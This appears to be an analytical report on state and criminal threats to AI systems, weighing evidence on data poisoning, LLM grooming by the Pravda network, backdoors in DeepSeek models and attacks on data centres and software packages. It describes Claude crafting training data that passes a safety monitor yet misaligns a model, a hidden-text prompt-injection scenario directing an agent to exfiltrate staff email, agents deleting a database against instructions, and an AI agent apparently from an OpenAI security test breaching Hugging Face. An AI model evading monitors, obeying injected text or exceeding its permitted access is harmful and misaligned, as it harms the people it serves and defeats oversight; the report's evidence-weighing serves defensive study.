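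In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed Claude to write training data that would pass a safety monitor and still make a small model misaligned. Claude succeeded after enough attempts, but it could practise against the monitor, which an outsider normally couldn't do. This is a good argument for keeping filters secret, as Banerjee and Aarne recommend.

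### The Pravda network

Banerjee and Aarne say that attacks on AI integrity are "already occurring in the wild", but their example is an individual's attack on a leading Chinese model. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and later used that text to get past R1's safeguards. Their source is an article that Pliny co-wrote. If the account is right, one person planted a working backdoor in R1 without inside access.

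The best-known foreign case is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports that the French agency Viginum traced the network to TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit group, estimated that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year. At that rate, it could publish the 250,000 documents in Banerjee and Aarne's example in about 25 days.

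Hardly anyone reads the articles. One of the network's English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network was probably meant for AI models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, had told a conference there in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark is good evidence that Russian propagandists have thought of influencing AI this way. The low readership is weaker evidence that the network was meant for AI models, because automated copying takes little effort and the people who run propaganda campaigns may just want to impress whoever pays them.

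NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. Its analysts asked about each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a deliberate attempt to get misinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claim in a third of the 450 answers, refuted it in almost half, and gave no clear answer in the rest.

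This doesn't show that the network caused a third of the answers to be wrong. Only 56 answers linked to its articles, so at least 95 of the roughly 151 that repeated a false claim did not. Two of the chatbots never cite sources, which explains part of the difference. But the network mostly copies claims from elsewhere, so a chatbot could have found the same falsehood on another site.

The audit also does not show that the network changed any model's weights. One chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, about two weeks before NewsGuard published its results. The chatbot almost certainly found the article through a web search, since developers rarely retrain and release a model that fast.

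Another team ran a test on 22 April 2025 and got much lower figures. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, reports that four chatbots supported a false claim in 21 of 416 answers, or 5 percent. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers, but used them to support a false claim in only four. The team entered 13 prompts repeatedly from Britain and Switzerland. Five came from NewsGuard, three were about well-known falsehoods, and five were about obscure claims that closely matched Pravda stories.

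All 34 citations came in answers to NewsGuard's prompts or to the obscure prompts. The researchers attribute this to "data voids", subjects with few good sources. If a user asks about an imaginary incident at a laboratory in Armenia, serious newspapers will have nothing on it, and a chatbot that searches the web may find only the site that invented the story.

The two audits differed in several ways that would affect the results. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were attempts to get misinformation. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if the chatbot repeated the claim with only a warning to be cautious. The later study tested fewer chatbots, and it ran almost seven weeks after NewsGuard's findings embarrassed the companies, so some of them may have fixed the problem. Its 416 answers also came from only 13 questions, so they are weaker evidence than they sound.

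The data-void theory convincingly explains how the false claims reach users, but it doesn't rule out a deliberate campaign. The researchers reasoned that successful grooming would produce Pravda citations on all sorts of subjects, but a sensible propagandist might instead concentrate on subjects with no competing sources. The researchers acknowledge that someone can create a data void artificially.

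### Later tests of Russian propaganda

Researchers returned to the question in 2026. InternetUA's *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) reports that Demos, a British think tank, tested claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an outlet founded by the Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. The Global Disinformation Index chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage for its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study from a NATO-accredited centre in Riga, examined answers about Latvia's parliamentary election.

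| Test | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 450 from ten chatbots | 34% repeated a false claim |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 416 from four chatbots | 5% supported a false claim |
| Demos, July 2026 | 3,000 from five models | About 17% supported the outlet's claims, and 52% refuted them |
| GDI, October 2026 | 128 from each of two models | 70% and 71% repeated contested or false claims |
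| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | 18,263 from four assistants | Cited hostile-state sources in 34.6% of Russian answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones |

The rates vary so much partly because the researchers asked very different questions. GDI looked for chatbots' weak spots, so its 70 percent rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. The Latvian figures measure citations, and a chatbot may cite a Russian source to contradict it.

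Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, built an automated test to ask questions on a larger scale. They found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested, especially in answer to general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots do give the Kremlin's view, they question it more than half the time. This fits well with the other results. Most users will seldom encounter the propaganda, but those who ask about obscure subjects or in Russian are more likely to.

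Propaganda seems to reach AI assistants mainly through web search. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that assistants did not use hostile-state sources more before the election, and they attribute the differences between languages mainly to how assistants find their sources. Propaganda could still get into training data. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) points out that Wikipedia pages cite the network, and AI developers train on Wikipedia.

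*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed the network's sites from its training text. That helps, but *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) found that a blocklist missed most of the search results that supported Russian propaganda, because mainstream sites carry it too.

Researchers could test whether propaganda has changed a model's weights by turning off web search and asking about claims that only Pravda sites had published by the model's training cutoff. If the model repeated details it could hardly have guessed, it must have learned them in training. Even then, the model would have learned a false story, which is much less dangerous than a backdoor that makes it write insecure code.

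### Hidden faults in Chinese models

If an American company built a product on a Chinese developer's open-weight model, the developer wouldn't need to break into anything to put a backdoor in the product, because the company itself would install the model.

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 model was more likely to write code with serious security flaws when the prompt mentioned subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, such as Tibet or the Uyghurs. The code had such flaws in 19 percent of cases when the prompt contained nothing politically sensitive, and in 27.2 percent when CrowdStrike said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

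A backdoor could produce this pattern, but CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested that the flaws might be an unintended side effect of training R1 to follow the Communist Party's line. The bird experiment shows how that could happen, because training a model on material about birds changed its answers on other subjects. Tibet would also be a strange trigger for sabotage aimed at the United States, since the word seldom comes up in American programming.

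The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. Agents built on one version of DeepSeek's R1 were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their task. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, that version of R1 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models did.

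The first two results are good reasons not to give R1 access to sensitive systems. They don't suggest sabotage, because anyone can exploit these weaknesses, including China's enemies, and a company that spent little on safety training would get the same results. The political bias is probably at least partly deliberate, since Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". But those rules are meant to control what people in China read. A developer that obeys them and then publishes the model's weights will export the bias whether or not it intends to influence Americans.

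A test can generally show what a model does but not why its developer made it that way. A trigger that could hardly arise by accident would be stronger evidence of intent. For example, if a model wrote insecure code only when a file contained a particular string of 20 random letters, somebody would almost certainly have planted the backdoor. Training records or messages between engineers might then show who did it.

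### Why a state might hold back

Banerjee and Aarne argue that states are more likely than anyone else to tamper with American models. States have the money, the skills and a record of sabotaging important technology, such as industrial control systems. They also have more and more to gain. A survey found that 64 percent of federal employees use AI daily or several times a week, and a compromised model could skew intelligence reports or put flaws into government software. Criminals have less reason to tamper with models because theft and ransom pay better. Terrorists would mostly be limited to crude methods.

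But Banerjee and Aarne think states show restraint because getting caught would bring diplomatic consequences and possible retaliation. Break-ins may also use up secret software flaws that a state would rather save for other targets. Banerjee and Aarne agree with sceptics that states are currently unlikely to try to make American models perform worse, because AI isn't yet central to weapons development. They expect this to change as armies come to depend on AI.

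Fear of being caught should discourage a state more from breaking into a laboratory than from planting text on the web, where it can easily pose as a hobbyist. But the saboteur can't control whether the planted text gets into a model, which is why Banerjee and Aarne call the method "spray and pray". Chinese developers also collect text from the web, so a Chinese intelligence service that poisoned public pages could end up with a backdoor in China's own models.

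Crovitz, Salvador and Mahmood argue in *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, a 2026 brief from the America First Policy Institute, that if one person could put a backdoor in DeepSeek's model, American companies are certainly vulnerable to states. They want the government to assume that adversaries will try, "if they have not done so already", and say the evidence suggests that the attempts will succeed. Assuming that adversaries will try is sensible when designing defences, but it isn't evidence of an attack. The experiments also don't justify such confidence that attempts will succeed, because none of the researchers poisoned a frontier model and got the backdoor through its whole training.

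Both reports were written to persuade the government that tampering is an urgent danger, so a known state backdoor in an American model would have been their best example. They use Pliny's experiment with DeepSeek instead. The lack of a known case is only moderately reassuring, because a state with a working backdoor would want to save it for a crisis, when using it would be worth the risk of discovery. The lack is therefore stronger evidence that no state has used a backdoor to cause obvious damage than that no state has planted one.

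## Government AI, military AI and data centres as targets

A state saving a backdoor for a crisis might well use it against the AI that the American government relies on. It could also attack that AI by simpler means, such as a stolen password or a drone. Physical attacks are hard to hide. When Iran damaged three American-owned data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, customers across the region lost service. Outsiders are far less likely to notice an attack on the government's software.

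### Ways to attack a government's AI

Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, is the American military's best-known AI system. It combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to help staff find and choose targets. It runs on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, writes that the military also runs Claude on AWS for some intelligence work. Kahn cites news reports that the military used Claude to identify targets and simulate battles during the strikes on Iran.

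Civilian agencies use chatbots, and some plan to use agents. The Department of Energy, for example, wants agents to automate scientific research. An attacker could use much the same methods against military and civilian systems:

| Method | Targeting software such as Maven | A chatbot or agent in a civilian agency |
|---|---|---|
| False inputs | Decoys or markings that make the model mistake a bus for a missile launcher | Forged records in an application for benefits |
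| Prompt injection | Instructions hidden in a captured document that an AI assistant summarises | Instructions hidden in an email or web page |
| Stolen credentials | An analyst's login, which opens intelligence and lists of targets | A clerk's login, which opens files and past conversations |
| Denial of service | Jammed communications, or damage to the data centre | A flood of requests |

Prompt injection works because a language model reads its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and can mistake text in the material for instructions. Suppose the Department of Labor has an agent that summarises public comments on a proposed rule and can also search staff email. Somebody submits a complaint about overtime pay and adds, in white type on a white background, an instruction to find emails about the rule and send them to an outside address. Staff see only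 the complaint, but the agent reads the hidden instruction too and may obey it. The attacker doesn't need a password, because anyone can submit a comment. The department could limit the danger by giving the agent no access to email, or by having a person approve whatever it sends.

Denial-of-service attacks can also exploit how models work. *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (2026), a Small Wars Journal article by an Army Reserve officer, describes "sponge examples", requests designed to use as much computing power as possible. It also describes an attack on the software that distributes work among a data centre's machines. An intruder can make overheated machines look idle so that the software sends them more work, and the resulting breakdown would look like an engineering fault.

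### Evidence of attacks on government software

The same article calls the AI in American defence systems the "next logical target set", but its real cases come from Ukraine's power grid. In October 2022 Sandworm, a Russian military intelligence unit, used the grid's own control software to trip circuit breakers during a missile attack. This is strong evidence that Russia can study a complicated system for months and then use it against its owners, but weaker evidence about AI, because a substation's controls are not a model that an attacker can fool. The article describes Chinese research into attacking AI only as "plausibly underway".

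The accidents that Crovitz and colleagues describe involved AI agents but no attacker. In July 2025 an agent made by the start-up Replit deleted a live database after its user had told it not to. Later, an agent belonging to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, began deleting her email, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. An attacker who hijacked an agent could cause the same damage, and the victim might mistake it for an accident.

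CAISI, the government's AI testing body, says security worries "hinder adoption" of agents in federal agencies. An agency that hasn't deployed any AI agents can't have one hijacked, so a lack of incidents would be little evidence of how well it could defend them. Low use wouldn't explain a lack of incidents involving chatbots, since most federal employees now use AI at least several times a week.

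*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) cites an anonymous source who said that a cyberattack had breached an unclassified CIA system in 2026. The system handles open-source intelligence, which analysts gather from the internet, commercial satellites and data brokers. If the CIA used AI to sort this material, an intruder could plant false reports for the model to read. But the source did not mention AI or say that the intruder had changed anything, and it was unclear who was responsible. On present evidence, this was an ordinary intrusion that reached the third step, access.

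None of these examples is a confirmed attack by a foreign state on the American government's AI.

### Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf

Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, early in the war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Amazon said a third, in Bahrain, was damaged when a drone landed nearby (Fortune, 2026). IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* dates the Emirates strikes to 2 March and the Bahrain strike to 4 March, but Amazon had described the damage at all three sites by the evening of 2 March, so the earlier date is much more likely.

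The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power. AWS divides each region into "availability zones", groups of data centres kept separate so that the zones should not all fail together. *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that two of the three zones in the Emirates went offline. It cites the Uptime Institute's view that this was the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider. Banks, payment services and delivery apps stopped working properly. The Bahrain region was disrupted again later in March.

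On 15 September, Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of the Emirati zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). By then the whole Bahrain region was effectively offline.

These strikes therefore reached the last step on the scale, harm, and were attacks even in the strict military sense. There is little doubt that Iran carried them out. RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran aimed at the Emirati sites, because its drones had been fairly precise and a data centre is a large target.

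It is much less clear that Iran was targeting AI. Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain strike was meant to identify the site's role in "supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities". Yet Amazon reported no direct hit in Bahrain, although a drone aimed at the building could have missed. RUSI thinks Iran almost certainly didn't know whether any American or Israeli military work was running at the sites. It suggests that Iran also wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf, hurt American technology companies and disrupt daily life. Those aims would have made sense even if the sites had held only ordinary commercial data, such as bank records.

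Maven and Claude run on AWS, but not necessarily in the Gulf. AWS has data centres all over the world, including separate ones for classified American work, and can move a customer's work between them. Kahn reports that it isn't publicly known whether the strikes affected American military computing, and that AWS would not comment on Iran's claim.

Iran's threats were more closely tied to AI. On 31 March the Revolutionary Guard threatened 18 companies, accusing them of helping to plan and monitor targets for American strikes, according to Capacity's *Iran’s IRGC lists US tech firms as ‘potential targets’* (2026). The list included Nvidia and Palantir, but also Boeing and JPMorgan. On 3 April a Guard general published a video with satellite images of Stargate, the AI campus for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that he threatened to strike it if the United States bombed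 Iranian power and desalination plants. His threat is good evidence that Iran sees a large AI data centre as useful leverage, but it does not show that Iran has tried to attack one.

Such a site would be hard to protect. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, points out that an attacker can take a data centre offline by destroying some of its chillers, which stand outside the computer halls. Fences and guards don't protect the chillers from drones. A model would be harder to stop if its owner had kept a copy of the weights and had enough spare chips to run it elsewhere.

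### Campaigns against new data centres

A foreign government could also slow American AI by persuading Americans not to build data centres. Such a campaign doesn't attack an AI system, but Eastman counts it as part of China's "war" on American AI, and members of Congress have asked the FBI to look into it.

The influence operation that Eastman cites is the best-documented case. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators who wrote their prompts in Chinese and posed as Americans. They used ChatGPT to make comic strips blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, then posted them on X beside links to real news stories. OpenAI thinks they probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. This is a fairly specific link to the Chinese state, but not to its leaders in Beijing.

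OpenAI put the campaign in the lowest category of a scale that measures how far influence operations spread, because it stayed on one platform and most of its posts got little or no response. OpenAI needs data centres, so it would benefit if people thought the opposition to them was foreign. This makes its admission that the campaign failed more believable than the same statement from a protest group.

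Walker (2026), in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, reports that in August X announced it had found 200,000 accounts suspected of belonging to a Chinese network, and that about 200 of them had posted about AI and energy. That is one in a thousand, so data centres were at most a minor topic for whoever ran the network.

Alethea, a company that tracks online threats, found Russian, Chinese and Iranian accounts and media spreading criticism of data centres. Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, reviewed Alethea's examples and concluded that nearly all of them repeated work by American journalists and researchers, often for readers outside the United States. For instance, pro-Russian accounts reposted thermal images that the American broadcaster PBS had already shown. Alethea accepts that foreign actors often don't invent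 falsehoods, and told Richards that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact".

Other accusations concern money. House Republicans allege that the Chinese Communist Party uses tax-exempt American groups against data centres, according to Nomani and Mizell (2026), in *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, accepts that a billionaire aligned with the party funds some fringe groups that now campaign against data centres, and that these groups have helped to block them in one or two places. But many angry residents also fought those projects and might have won without the groups. Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a huge project in Utah, claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that protest organisers were proxies for China, but later said he had no evidence. He now faces a defamation suit.

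Polls make a large foreign effect on opposition to data centres unlikely. Masley cites surveys by the news site Heatmap in which voters were evenly split on a nearby data centre in August 2025 but opposed one by 71 to 21 percent the following May. Comic strips that almost nobody saw can't explain a change that big, but worries about electricity bills could. In a letter to the FBI, a House committee cited an estimate that opposition had delayed or obstructed $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia. That estimate covers all opposition and doesn't measure how much of it foreigners caused.

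### The November 2026 outages

On 11 November 2026 a fault disrupted Microsoft's email and office software around the world. Two days later a failure in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase had trouble with payments on 16 November. On 17 November Apple's services failed, and the NSA lost an internal network it uses to communicate classified information.

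Many people suspected an attack. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were connected or that anyone had caused them deliberately. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the NSA's outage on security updates. In October, AI had helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a language that runs much of the web. Clayton said that some systems did "not come back up" after staff fixed the flaws. The NSA cited "scheduled routine maintenance". The two accounts are compatible if staff installed the updates during planned maintenance.

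Clayton explained the outage on the day it happened, when investigators could hardly have ruled out a skilled intruder. The explanation is still more convincing than a bare denial because it names a common cause. Whittaker (2026), who has reported on security for more than a decade, observes in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?* that large outages almost never turn out to be cyberattacks. Microsoft also traced its failure partly to a hidden defect in a network fix. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real Reason Why Everything Seems to Be Crashing*, Adam Segal similarly attributes the whole series of outages to organisations fixing things fast and accidentally breaking them.

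Even if a hacker had caused the NSA's outage, the known target would have been a communications network, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that it was an AI system. The CIA breach became public a week after the NSA's outage, and only because people talked to reporters. The breach had not grounded flights or stopped email. Spies who want to keep reading a system will try not to break it, so outages are a poor guide to whether spies are at work.

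### Why outsiders can judge so little

Amazon had to tell customers about the damage in the Gulf because their services had stopped. But if a foreign spy fooled Maven, the people affected would be soldiers and analysts who are not allowed to discuss it. The public doesn't know exactly what the military's models do or where they run. RUSI points out that cloud companies don't publish client lists or say where they host each client's work.

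The military also has a good reason to keep quiet after an attack. Iran said it struck the data centre in Bahrain to find out what the centre did for American forces. If the Pentagon had announced whether an intelligence system went down that morning, Iran would have learned either that American forces relied on the centre or that it should aim somewhere else.

The government may not always know what happened either. If Maven labels a school bus as a missile launcher, the cause could be a decoy, an old photograph or an ordinary mistake by the model. Investigators would need the original image, the model's output and a record of what staff did next, all of which are likely to be classified. Inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees can ask for these records, but can't freely publish what they find.

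## Telling an attack on AI from an ordinary intrusion

Good records can also show whether an intruder was interested in AI. Criminals and spies have many reasons to break into an AI company that don't involve its models. An AI-specific attack either exploits something only an AI system has, such as a model's behaviour, or steals it, such as a model's weights. An ordinary intrusion uses general methods and could happen to anyone.

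### Four questions to ask

1. What was the way in?
2. What did the intruder take or change?
3. Would the same act make sense against a company with no AI?
4. Which records would show the difference?

Whether an intrusion counts as an attack on AI usually depends more on what the intruder took or changed than on how they got in. An intruder who guesses an engineer's password and then copies a model's weights has carried out an AI-specific attack. Intruders sometimes get in through a weakness that exists only because of AI, as when an agent follows an instruction hidden in an email, but more often they use a stolen password or a server that nobody updated. This distinction can't be applied to the November 2026 outages, because nobody has shown that there was an intruder.

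One way to check the motive is to ask whether the same attack would make sense against a company with no AI. A criminal could still lock a furniture maker's files and demand a ransom, but a saboteur would find no model to backdoor. The test is less helpful when someone breaks into hundreds of companies at once, since the intruder may care about only a few of them.

The records that could settle the matter are mostly inside the victim's own systems:

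| Record | After an ordinary intrusion | After an attack on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Network logs | Emails or documents leaving | A very large transfer, about the size of the weights |
| Access to weight storage | Only the usual people and programs reading the files | An account with no need for the weights reading all of them |
| API traffic | Normal use, or a stolen key running up a bill | Patterns that reveal distillation |
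| Training-data history | A known source for every document | Documents that nobody can account for |
| Model behaviour | The same results on a fixed set of tests as an earlier saved copy | A new behaviour that no planned training explains |

A company can only check records that it kept, so a report of "no evidence of theft" is reassuring if the company logs every attempt to read its weights, but otherwise means very little.

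### What MITRE ATLAS adds

Security teams already have a shared vocabulary for ordinary intrusions. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the American government, publishes ATT&CK, a catalogue of hackers' methods grouped by purpose, such as getting in, stealing passwords or sending data out. It covers phishing emails whether the target is an AI laboratory or a bank.

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue has the same structure but covers attacks on AI, such as poisoning a model's training data or making small changes to an image so that a model misreads it. It also includes preparations that have no equivalent in an ordinary intrusion, such as building a copy of a model to practise on. Krawczyk and colleagues point out that security teams can feed ATLAS into the threat-monitoring systems they already use. Other guides, such as Google's, mainly advise on good practice.

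An investigator can check which catalogue describes each step of an intrusion. If ATT&CK covers every step, the intrusion was probably ordinary. The main exception is the theft of model weights, which a thief can copy by the same methods as any other large file, so the investigator has to look at what was in the file.

Krawczyk and colleagues cite an analysis of 500 attacks in an ATLAS data set. It found that 53.6 percent exploited weaknesses in the model itself, 35.2 percent in its data and 11.2 percent in how it was deployed. Another study found 89 real-world scenarios in ATLAS and the AI Incident Database. These figures don't measure how often foreign states attack AI, and ATLAS's case studies include exercises in which researchers attacked a system to test it.

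### Warning signs and incident reports for AI

After an ordinary intrusion, investigators publish indicators of compromise, technical traces that other companies can look for in their own records. A typical one is a harmful file's fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents. Changing even one character in the file changes the fingerprint.

This makes fingerprints a poor way to recognise a tampered model. Training the model for another minute gives it a new fingerprint, but the backdoor may still work. Krawczyk and colleagues therefore discuss ways to measure how closely a suspicious model or data set resembles a known bad one, as well as indicators for each stage of building an AI system. But thousands of honest developers adapt the same few open models, so a search for resemblance could produce many false alarms.

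There aren't yet many recorded attacks on AI to compare a new incident against. Krawczyk and colleagues found only 40 vulnerabilities and ten reports on the website of AVID, an open database of AI weaknesses. In one of the reports, a model judged the sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" differently depending on the country, which is a real fault but not an attack. The AI Incident Database has optional fields for details such as an attacker's intent, but contributors often leave them empty, so it is a poor tool for counting deliberate attacks.

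Agents need longer incident reports than chatbots, because the cause of a bad action may come many steps earlier. Pustozerova and colleagues consulted 23 experts on what these reports should contain. They recommend recording the agent's messages, the tools it used, what it read from and wrote to its memory, and which tasks it passed to other agents. If an agent sends a customer list to a stranger on Friday, and its memory log shows that it saved an instruction from an unknown sender's email on Tuesday, this was probably an attack. Without the log, the company might conclude that the model had made a mistake.

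The experts also warned that detailed reports could expose private data and that attackers might target the reporting system.

Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish security, which protects an AI system from malicious outsiders, from safety, which protects outsiders from the AI system. An incident report has to make clear which one failed. Hugging Face could not tell at first when it was the victim of an incident in July 2026.

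### The Axios package

Axios (not the news site) is a free software package that JavaScript programs use to send requests over the web. Developers download it more than 70 million times a week, according to Microsoft (2026). On 31 March 2026, an intruder who had taken over a maintainer's account published two poisoned versions. Installing either one also installed a hidden program that let the intruder control the computer. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*, a Google report (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026), places the attack within a three-hour window that night.

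Microsoft and Google both blame North Korean hackers. Microsoft calls the group Sapphire Sleet and says it overlaps with the one Google calls UNC1069. Both companies say the hackers are mainly after money. According to Microsoft, they chiefly want to steal cryptocurrency, along with technology for trading it.

OpenAI was among the victims. It uses an automatic process to prepare its Mac apps, and that process downloaded and ran one of the poisoned versions. The process had access to a certificate that Macs use to check that apps such as ChatGPT and Codex come from OpenAI. A thief with that certificate could have passed off a fake ChatGPT app as the real one.

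OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the intruder probably didn't get the certificate, partly because of the order of the steps in the process. OpenAI replaced the certificate anyway and hired outside investigators. It found no evidence that anyone had reached its users' data or its intellectual property, or altered its software. But the intruder's program did run, so the incident belongs on the third step of the scale, access.

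There is also no good evidence that AI was the target. The hackers got in through a package that many kinds of companies use, and games companies have signing certificates too. Datadog Security Labs reports that the attack affected several components maintained by Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems. OpenAI traced its own exposure to a mistake in its settings, which did not tie the process to one fixed version of the software or impose a waiting period on new packages. That mistake made OpenAI a victim without the hackers having singled it out.

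A broad attack can still have a narrow aim. In 2020 Russian spies hid a backdoor in an update from the software company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed it, but the spies went further into the networks of only about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The North Korean hackers could have looked through their victims in the same way and noticed OpenAI. Investigators could tell from network logs whether the hackers sent OpenAI's machine any special commands, and nothing OpenAI has published suggests that they did.

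Microsoft (2026) says with high confidence that the same group, Sapphire Sleet, was behind a June attack on more than 140 packages from Mastra, which developers use to build AI agents. Nearly everyone who installs Mastra works with AI, so the hackers must have expected to reach AI developers. But the security company Corgea (2026) lists cloud passwords and data from cryptocurrency wallets, as well as API keys for language models, among the things exposed on affected computers. A group looking for wallets would have had good reason to attack Mastra even if it had no interest in AI. If the hackers had ignored the wallets and copied only training data, we would have much better evidence that they were targeting AI.

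OpenAI also responded to an attack through TanStack, another collection of JavaScript tools. It again replaced its certificates and found no sign that anyone had misused them. It had started to tighten its defences after the Axios attack.

### Stolen API keys

An API key is a string of characters that a program sends to a service to show that it is allowed in, much like a password. A company may have one key for its payroll service, another for its cloud storage and a third for Claude. We therefore learn very little from the theft of an API key until we know which service it gives access to.

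*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) reports that in companies, the accounts and keys used by programs outnumber those used by people by more than 80 to one. State hackers want keys because these often give broad access and keep working for a long time. Kurtz and Krawiecka say that Silk Typhoon, a hacking group that works for the Chinese state, has gone after login details at companies that sell software for managing administrators' accounts.

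In December 2024 the US Treasury disclosed that hackers had used a key stolen from the software company BeyondTrust to get into Treasury employees' computers and read unclassified documents. Later reports identified the hackers as Silk Typhoon. The theft was serious espionage, but neither how the hackers got in nor the documents they read had anything to do with AI.

Kurtz and Krawiecka argue that Silk Typhoon and other state groups are already exploiting weaknesses in "AI identity". But they use that term for many kinds of automated account besides those of AI agents. They also blame the worldwide CrowdStrike outage of 2024 on "a single ungoverned automated agent", although the cause was a faulty security software update that involved neither an AI agent nor an attacker. If Silk Typhoon used a key to read a laboratory's model weights, that would be a much better example of a state attack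 on AI.

Criminals may steal keys to AI services simply to sell the access. Some of the proxy services that resell Claude in China use keys stolen from real companies. Suppose a thief finds a key belonging to a chain of dentists, with a spending limit of $5,000 a month. Having paid nothing for the key, the thief can profit even by reselling the access at a tenth of the official price. If buyers use the full limit, the thief makes $500 a month and the dentists get a bill for $5,000.

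Larsen and colleagues describe how a criminal group called TeamPCP put malicious code in LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to many companies' AI models. The group used it to steal login details and later extort victims. A single LiteLLM installation may hold keys to several AI services, so it is a good place to look for such keys. But the group also put malicious code in Trivy, a tool that finds security flaws, so it probably wanted valuable credentials of any kind. Larsen and colleagues estimate that hundreds of thousands of stolen secrets could be circulating after the recent attacks on software packages.

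Whether the use of a stolen AI key is an ordinary intrusion or an attack on AI depends on what the thief's customers do with it. If they use it to write essays, the key's owner loses money and the model is unaffected. Criminals did much the same before chatbots became popular, when they used stolen cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency. If the customer is a laboratory that collects the answers to train a rival model, it is using the key for distillation. The dentists couldn't tell these uses apart from their bill, but the company that runs the model could look at the requests.

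### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, an American company, runs a website where developers share models and data sets. In July 2026 its AI-based monitoring system connected several warning signs pointing to a break-in. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder had used a malicious data set to run commands on one of the company's machines, then collected login details and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

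The speed of the attack suggested that software was carrying it out. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later timeline in which Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds.

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole intrusion. It thought the system was built on a security research tool but didn't know which model it used. It suggested either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open one. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement and did not accuse any country or company in its announcement. On 20 July Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the case, which still had no known culprit, as one of the first documented cyberattacks driven by an AI agent.

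Hugging Face's staff first tried using leading commercial models for the investigation, but safeguards blocked their requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then used GLM-5.2, an open model from Zhipu that they could run on their own computers. Zhipu is one of the Chinese companies that American agencies accuse of distillation.

OpenAI had already missed some clues. According to its technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool detected suspicious network activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents taking a cybersecurity test, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

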